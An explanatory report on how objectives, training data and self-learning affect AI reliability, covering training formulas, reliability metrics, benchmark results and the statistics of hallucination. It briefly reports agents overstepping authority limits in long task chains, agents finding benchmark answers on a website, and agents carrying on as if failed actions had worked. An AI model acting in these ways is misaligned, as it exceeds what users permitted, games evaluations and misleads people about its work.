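# How objectives, training data and self-learning determine the reliability of AI systems

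## How do an objective, training data and self-learning shape what an AI system does?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use get their behaviour from training rather than from developers' instructions for each situation. Developers choose a quantity for the system to increase or reduce, called its *objective*, and collect *training data*, which consists of examples, ratings and records of earlier tasks. They then run a procedure that adjusts the system until it does well on the examples. Many systems also use *self-learning*, which means they change in response to their own outputs, their experience or their users' reactions, without people supplying the correct answers.

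An AI system's objective, training data and self-learning do much to determine its reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does what people mean it to do. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), a review of whether European consumer law can cope with software that makes contracts for consumers, states that functionality and reliability "heavily depend" on computing power, the programming of the algorithm and its objectives, the training data, and any capacity for self-learning. The review offers this as background to its legal analysis and does not test it.

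### Written rules and learned parameters

Suppose a programmer wants software that recommends an electricity tariff. She could write a rule that recommends the tariff with the cheap night rate to any household that uses more than 30% of its electricity at night. Anyone can read that rule, check it against the price list and correct it when prices change.

A learned system has no such line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and training strengthens or weakens the connections whenever the output is wrong. The strengths of these connections, known as weights, make up most of the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training can change. What the system has learned about night rates is spread across a great many of them. A developer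 who dislikes the result therefore has no single rule to edit, and usually has to change the objective or the data and train again. But the system can do things for which nobody knows how to write the rules, such as reading the small print of a tariff that is new to it.

### The training formula

Training needs a measure of error. The *loss* is a number for how far one output of the model lies from the output in the data, and a lower loss is better. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, give the basic formula:

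$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y^{(n)}, f(x^{(n)};\theta)\big)$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is one input from the data, $y^{(n)}$ is the output paired with it, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The model $f$ turns an input into a prediction, $\theta$ stands for all its parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a single pair. Adding up the losses and dividing by $N$ gives the average loss. Training picks the parameter values that make this average as small as possible, which "arg min" denotes.

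A model with one parameter can show how training works. The parameter is a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and the model predicts a household's yearly bill by multiplying that price by its consumption. The data are three invented households: one used 2,000 kWh and paid £620, one used 3,000 kWh and paid £900, and one used 4,000 kWh and paid £1,180. If the loss is the squared error, a price of 25p gives an average loss of 23,100, and a price of 30p gives about 267. Training arrives at roughly 29.9p, where the loss is lowest. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody can solve for them directly. Instead, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats.

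The formula averages the loss over the training data, but developers want a low average loss on the cases the system will meet in use. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that nobody can compute that second average, because nobody knows the probability distribution that produces those cases. Developers therefore use the training average as a substitute, which can mislead them. The model may have fitted accidents of the particular sample, which is known as overfitting. The sample may also leave out some kind of case, so that mistakes on such cases add nothing to the average and lowering it does not require correcting them.

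The objective determines $\mathcal{L}$, and the data supply the pairs. In self-learning, the system generates some of the pairs itself.

### How developers make a foundation model

A *foundation model* is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Its parameters start at random values, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns language by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a stretch of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Pretraining has no other objective, so it rewards true or helpful answers only to the extent that the text contains them.

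Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it uses vast amounts of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers every stage of that model's training and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and material that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. OpenAI also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and tasks that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. Some of the data came from earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The summary doesn't give proportions, so outsiders can't tell from it how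 much of the model's behaviour comes from synthetic text.

The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. *Post-training* turns it into one. In one part of post-training, people write demonstrations of good answers, and the model trains on them with the same loss as before. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward may come from human judgements, often through a *reward model*, a second model that has learned from people's preferences to score answers. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead. Reinforcement learning changes the objective from matching text to earning a score. That score is often a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in, such as a thumbs-up, for what people want.

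*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that suitable forms of reinforcement learning amount mathematically to applying the pretraining loss to the model's own successful answers. In this system, the model answers the same question several times. Each correct answer gets a weight of one divided by the share of attempts that succeeded, and each wrong answer gets a weight of zero. The model then trains on the weighted answers as though they were text from a corpus. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each correct answer gets a weight of 4. If none is right, the model learns nothing from that question.

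They conclude that making a foundation model amounts to deciding which data it learns from, in what proportions, and when. In a controlled test on reasoning puzzles, mixing the sources gave higher accuracy than using them one after another with the same total computation. The model had only 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The algebra is more useful here because it doesn't depend on model size, but it doesn't remove the need for an objective. Someone still has to decide which answers count as successes, and if the grader passes a bad answer, the model trains on it exactly as it would on a good one.

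The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, trying different strategies and recognising their own mistakes. Rewards and self-generated answers therefore shape more of a current model's behaviour than they did a few years ago.

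Before release, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters and tools. The company that builds the model is the *provider*. A company that puts it into a product and gives it instructions, such as an energy supplier with a customer-service chatbot, is the *deployer*. The two may be different firms with different aims.

After release, the parameters usually stay the same until the provider issues a new version, which may have learned from conversations with the old one. But a system can also change its behaviour without changing its parameters, by keeping notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes a memory for later conversations to start from. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions. The memory can also be out of date. In one of OpenAI's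 examples of this problem, which the new version of the memory system addresses, a user asks for a take-away that is still open, and ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore even though the user has left.

### An invented example: two electricity tariffs

In this example with made-up figures, an assistant recommends one of two tariffs. Tariff A costs a household £900 a year, and 40% of users accept it when the assistant recommends it. Tariff B costs £980 and comes with a gift, and 60% accept it.

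If the objective is accepted offers, the assistant should offer B. Out of 1,000 users, 600 will say yes instead of 400, and those 600 will together pay £48,000 a year more than they would have paid on A. If the objective is the lowest cost to the household, the assistant should offer A. The prices, the users and the software are the same in both cases, and nothing has malfunctioned in either. (Lowest cost is itself a proxy. A household that values the gift at more than £80 is better off with B, and the cost objective takes no account of that.)

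Even with the better objective, the assistant can give bad recommendations if its data leave out some kinds of household. Suppose A charges a flat 30p per kWh, while B charges 36p by day and 16p at night. The assistant has learned its costs from the records of households that use 3,000 kWh a year, 500 of them at night. For them, B costs £900 plus £80, which gives the £980. The records contain no households that use most of their power in the evening and overnight, for instance to charge a car. A household that uses half its 3,000 kWh at night would pay £540 plus £240 on B, or £780, which is £120 less than on A, but the assistant still recommends A. If half of all households were like that one, B's true average would be £880, below A's £900, and the assistant would be wrong about which tariff is cheaper on average. It would still do very well in any test that used the same records.

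Suppose the assistant then learns from experience. It recommends A, households sign up for A, and the only bills that come in are for A. Its estimate for B therefore stays at £980, however many night-time households it serves. More data arrive every month, but they come only from choices the assistant has already made, so the mistake doesn't shrink.

Bad luck can also cause this, even with no gap in the records. Suppose the assistant whose objective is accepted offers starts with no data. It offers each tariff once, then always offers whichever has the higher acceptance rate so far. With a probability of 16% (0.4 × 0.4), the first user to see B refuses it and the first user to see A accepts. B's acceptance rate is then zero. A's rate can fall but never reach zero, because A has one acceptance, so the assistant will not offer B again, although B is the better choice by its own objective.

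Theorists call this a greedy algorithm, one that always takes the option that looks best so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a similar case in which the learner gets stuck with probability 1/4, and its losses then grow in proportion to how long it runs. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain substantially likely even after many initial samples. The standard remedy is to explore, which means deliberately offering the less-tried option now and then. The drawback is that some users receive an offer that the assistant currently rates as worse.

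Not every greedy learner gets stuck. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that one succeeds, roughly, when it knows enough about the structure of the problem to recognise a bad option from that option's own results. An assistant that knew B's two rates and when each household used its power could calculate each bill on B without anybody signing up for it. This calculation is a rule of the same kind as the programmer's 30% rule, and where somebody can write such a rule, it is probably safer than learning the answer from records.

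### When the system acts

So far the assistant has only given advice. An *AI agent* plans and takes actions, such as buying or booking, toward a goal that someone has given it. In the example, four users in ten turn B down. Their refusals protect them and provide the assistant with information about its offers. If the assistant signs the contract itself, that protection and information disappear. An agent with accepted offers as its objective would score 100% whatever it chose, because it would accept its own offers.

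Agents also work unsupervised for longer stretches. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer and browser. In one test, OpenAI gave them chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so explicitly. When the number of tasks between the first and the last increased from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate overstep, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. No run produced a severe breach. The test measured whether the agents obeyed limits, not the quality of their purchases, but it suggests that moderate oversteps become more common as chains of unsupervised work get longer.

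The European Law Institute took the position in 2023 that a consumer who deploys a digital assistant bears the legal effects of everything it does, and that designers must in return let the consumer keep ultimate control. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced the resulting model rules, which are proposals, not law. Under the 2023 position, the household that charges its car at night would be a customer on tariff A as soon as its agent signed, and would pay £120 a year more than on tariff B. It might have a claim against the agent's provider, but it would first have to notice that B was cheaper.

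## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable, and how reliable are current ones?

Developers usually sum up an AI agent's performance as *accuracy*, the share of test tasks that it completes correctly. Accuracy leaves out much of what a household would want to know before letting an agent sign its energy contract, such as whether the agent would choose the same tariff tomorrow or if the request were worded differently, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how much its mistakes would cost.

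*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies engineers' stricter idea of reliability to AI. The paper defines a system as reliable if users can depend on it to do its job for a set length of time in a set range of conditions, and there is clear evidence that they can. That evidence no longer applies once somebody changes the model, its instructions or its tools. The paper also counts an agent as reliable when it detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person.

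This definition is hard to apply strictly to agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure (an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route), and that nobody can list in advance the tasks and conditions an agent will meet. The paper therefore measures four aspects of behaviour that recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power and cars: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

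### Consistency

A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}_t$ for task number $t$. Over $T$ tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

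Two agents with 90% accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily users can work around their failures. Suppose each has ten kinds of booking to make. One agent always completes nine and always fails the tenth, say because it can't handle child fares. Its outcome consistency is 1, and a user who knows about the problem can book child fares by hand. The other agent succeeds nine times out of ten on every kind of booking. Its outcome consistency is 0.64, and its user can't tell which bookings to check.

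A system can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, an assistant might recommend tariff A to every household that charges its car at night, even though each of them would pay less on another tariff.

Researchers also use two measures with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

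$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.9, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is only 43%. Pass@k is a sensible measure when somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests. It is much less useful for an agent that buys things such as flights, because the user would have to pay for every purchase to keep the best one.

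The 43% applies to the second booking agent, which has a 90% chance of success on every task. For the first, which fails only on child fares and always fails on those, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. So average accuracy doesn't determine pass^k, and researchers have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find it. They estimate pass^k for a task as the share of possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeds. If five of six runs succeed, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%.

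### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when conditions change. The Princeton team measure it by dividing the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75. The team also test what happens when tools fail and when data arrive in an unfamiliar format, such as a date written another way.

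Predictability depends on how far a user can trust the agent's stated confidence. Part of this is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. To calculate it, the researchers sort tasks into $B$ bins by confidence:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of tasks in the bin that succeeded, and $\bar{c}_b$ is the average confidence in the bin. Suppose an agent assigns 90% confidence to each of 50 tasks and completes 35 of them (70%), then assigns 60% confidence to each of another 50 and completes 30 (60%). The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.2 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.1, so calibration is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

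An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user still can't tell which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure *discrimination*, the probability that the agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. Confidence unrelated to success scores about 0.5.

They use "safety" narrowly, to mean that the agent breaks few rules and does limited harm when it does break them:

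$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

$S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity across tasks with a violation, counting low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 tasks out of 100, with three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation. The average severity is 0.44, and the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or 0.98. That looks excellent, even though one customer in a hundred may have lost a lot of money. The team therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

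### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The test then compares the final database with the correct one.

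The agents did every task five times. The team then rewrote each instruction five ways to imitate real users, with typos and sentence fragments. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, renamed data fields and changed formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and another AI model checked the records for broken rules.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the Princeton team's results website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable on GAIA.

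The separate scores are more informative than the overall one. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80, probably because it failed the same tasks each time. The agent that scored 0.55 was right about half the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

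Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated or got worse. The most accurate agent of all, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, which is hardly better than chance. Its confidence would barely help a user decide which answers to check.

The newest models also broke rules far less often than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to handle money. Serious violations were rare.

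Most agents were robust to failing tools and changed formats. Their scores varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96, when the instructions were rephrased. This is odd, because a reworded request seems a smaller obstacle than a broken tool.

The main finding needs some qualification. The overall score had limited room to rise, because robustness makes up a third of it and every agent already scored at least 0.84 on robustness. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their data at the time would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

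The tests are also narrow. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving only 26 usable, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Each test used only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, and another scaffold might give different results. Where possible, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. The safety scores depend on an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

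The team have corrected two problems since the first draft. Their original consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all, so the range of 30% to 75% in the blog post is too low. They also found and blocked three ways agents could access the GAIA answers, such as visiting a website that hosted them.

### Newer models

The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers had collected the questions. Most people find its 544 questions easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

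The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. To pass a group of four questions, a model must answer each question correctly four times out of four, so it needs 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models passed 86% of groups on average.

| Model | Single answer right | Same question right four times out of four | Whole group right, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
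| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Kelly and colleagues use the term "reliability gap" for the difference between solving a group at least once and solving it every time. The term can be misleading for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its score barely drops from the first column to the second, so it hardly varies from run to run. Its score falls in the last column because it lacks the ability to answer about 2% of the questions, which it practically never gets right, and one such question is enough to fail a group. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over all 18 models, inconsistency between tries and lack of ability on particular questions each account for roughly half of the shortfall.

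The exam is also harder than everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The top nine models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only groups and 64% to 89% of the groups with images. An agent that works from screenshots of web pages may therefore have more trouble than one that reads the text, though the exam didn't test agents.

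Other studies did, and found larger gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked the database for missing, wrong or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. The two models differed by about 9 points in how often their runs succeeded, but by about 30 points in the share of tasks they completed every time.

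The Claude result is better than it may look, because there is a large group of tasks that the model can do every time. If it had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is 0.03%). The difficulty for a business is finding out which tasks the model can do every time.

In the same study, about 80% of failures involved trouble with tools. Typically an agent looked something up without success, or tried an action without meeting its conditions, and didn't recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Agents scored high for coping with faults in the Princeton study, probably because most of those faults were temporary, such as timeouts, where trying again often works, whereas a failed lookup calls for a different plan.

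*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) also suggests that the Princeton tests were too gentle to show how fragile agents can be. When hazards were added to clean tasks, the scores of the five models that had done best on the clean versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model could no longer complete on any attempt, so running the agent again would not have helped much.

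The choice between pass@k and pass^k can change which model looks better. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The Claude model is the better choice for a programmer who can test several attempts, while someone who gets only one attempt might well prefer GPT-6 Astra.

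Repeated runs also show that a single test result can be a poor measure of reliability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. The average score barely changed on repeat runs because worse results on some tasks cancelled out better results on others.

On a long task, an agent has to get many steps right in a row. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that multiplying the success rates of the steps, as with pass^k, underestimates how often models complete the whole chain. The 19 models tested completed 93% of single steps and 74% of 20-step chains, excluding chains that no model could complete. The success rate on the chains was 33 percentage points higher than multiplication predicted. The best and worst models were 7 points apart in what they could do at least once in five tries, but 44 points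 apart in what they could do all five times.

### Does enough accuracy make the other measures redundant?

An agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, and it could correctly claim 100% confidence every time. One might therefore argue that developers should focus only on making models more capable, because reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the booking agents did. An agent with high accuracy in a test may also fail when a customer phrases the same request differently.

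A more modest version of the objection is that 99% accuracy might be good enough, even if the remaining 1% of failures are unpredictable. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues disagree when an agent works alone and the stakes are high. They would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before they stopped worrying about reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Their concern has some merit, since an agent that makes ten purchases a week gets about five wrong a year at 99% accuracy, but only about one every two years at 99.9%. Five wrong purchases a year may be tolerable for groceries, but probably not for flights.

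They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless, but an agent that handles refunds should be consistent.

Results from newer models support the objection more than the Princeton study did. In *Humanity's First Exam*, ranking the models by single answers gives almost the same order as ranking them by whole groups. Only two pairs of neighbours change places, and the most accurate model is also the most dependable. This suggests that accuracy is a fairly good guide to consistency on short questions, but it is a poorer guide for agents with longer tasks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the clean tasks and first when the hazards were present, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third to eighth. Shopping and booking are more like those tasks than like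 counting mugs, so a buyer who chose an agent by its accuracy alone could easily pick the wrong one.

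## Why does learning to predict text lead to confident mistakes?

A buyer could tolerate an agent's mistakes more easily if the agent marked the answers that were uncertain. Instead, language models often give specific, false answers that are worded as fluently as true ones, which researchers call *hallucination*. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

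The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such answers to two causes. Pretraining creates a tendency to make things up, and later training doesn't remove it because most tests of language models reward guessing.

### Predicting text and stating truths

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each text, whether or not that text is true.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference between predicting text and generating it with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes sentences like this one unprompted, they will nearly always be false.

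Suppose a biography gives a name that did not appear in the model's training data, followed by "was born on". A date comes next, but the model has no evidence about which one. It minimises its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9. If it puts 90% on "a date I don't know" and spreads 10% over the dates, the loss rises to 8.2, because biographies hardly ever continue that way. Training therefore pushes the model towards naming a date. When it generates text, it picks one of the 365 and is wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only the chosen date, not that the model gave every date the same probability.

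### From classifying statements to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem that holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many admissions of ignorance. The paper starts with the task of recognising true statements, which is easier than writing them.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. In the "is-it-valid" problem, half of the test statements come from real text, and are valid, and half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. It accepts a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$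 is the share of test statements that it misclassifies, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The first correction term is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is about 1/364, or 0.3%, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and their total probability in real text.

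Suppose the statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people who come up equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. For the other 200 people, it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over 200 × 365 = 73,000 statements, giving each a probability of 1 in 365,000. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000, and the classifier rejects all 73,000 statements, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The 800 learned birthdays have 80% of the probability both in the model and in real text, so $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the model must generate errors at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7% of the time, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

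The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights statements. A false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ in the model's output, but its weight in the test is only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. A true statement that the classifier rejects also has half its normal weight in the test. The model gives each rejected true statement very little probability, but if $\delta$ is small, it must still give all the rejected statements together roughly the right total probability. Most of that total therefore goes to false statements.

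The model in the example could avoid every error by putting all its probability on the 800 birthdays it has learned. Then $\delta$ would be 20%, and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. But the model would give the other 200 true birthdays a probability of zero, and its loss on any text containing one would be infinite, so pretraining discourages this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down, so if $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss.

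They describe a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration, which can be confusing because calibration is normally a virtue. In this theorem, it means that the model produces statements roughly as often as people write them. The Princeton researchers instead measured whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate. A model can say "I don't know" at the right moments and still be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

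### Facts that appear only once

The theorem becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. The next term contains the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

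The facts a model has seen indicate how many it hasn't seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and it can only guess them. After pretraining, it should therefore get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong, not just 20% of the ones it saw once.

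The 20% is a rounded figure for very large datasets. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives 18% for 100 million training examples and only about 8% for one million. But the team also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so a much stronger bound of this kind is impossible.

The proof assumes that every wrong date is as plausible as the right one. Real facts are often partly predictable, which makes guessing easier. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the bound also needs an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, because without it the bound becomes trivial for large training sets.

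In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained a very simple model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records with details such as actors, titles and directors. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. False records increased only half as much as facts seen once, but calibration also worsened, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once.

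They then made calibration worse on purpose by training T5-small, an old and small language model, on invented biographies and repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The model became overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but would have kept improving without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. So the theory seems right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't yet give developers a reliable way to reduce hallucinations.

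The singleton bound doesn't explain every hallucination. As the theory predicts, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training data. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites and in CVs, and models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

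### Likely text and right answers

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, but it could in principle learn the rules of arithmetic or spelling. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that follow rules. Earlier models still made such errors, and the wrong answer was often more likely as text than the right one.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had predicted this from the training objective. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it.) They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks in which the likelihood of the answer should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. For reversing a list of words, the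 figures were 97% and 53%.

GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed with 7/5 and 31. When it decoded a message written in a cipher with an unusual shift, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," but the message actually said that something had not been exactly planned from the beginning.

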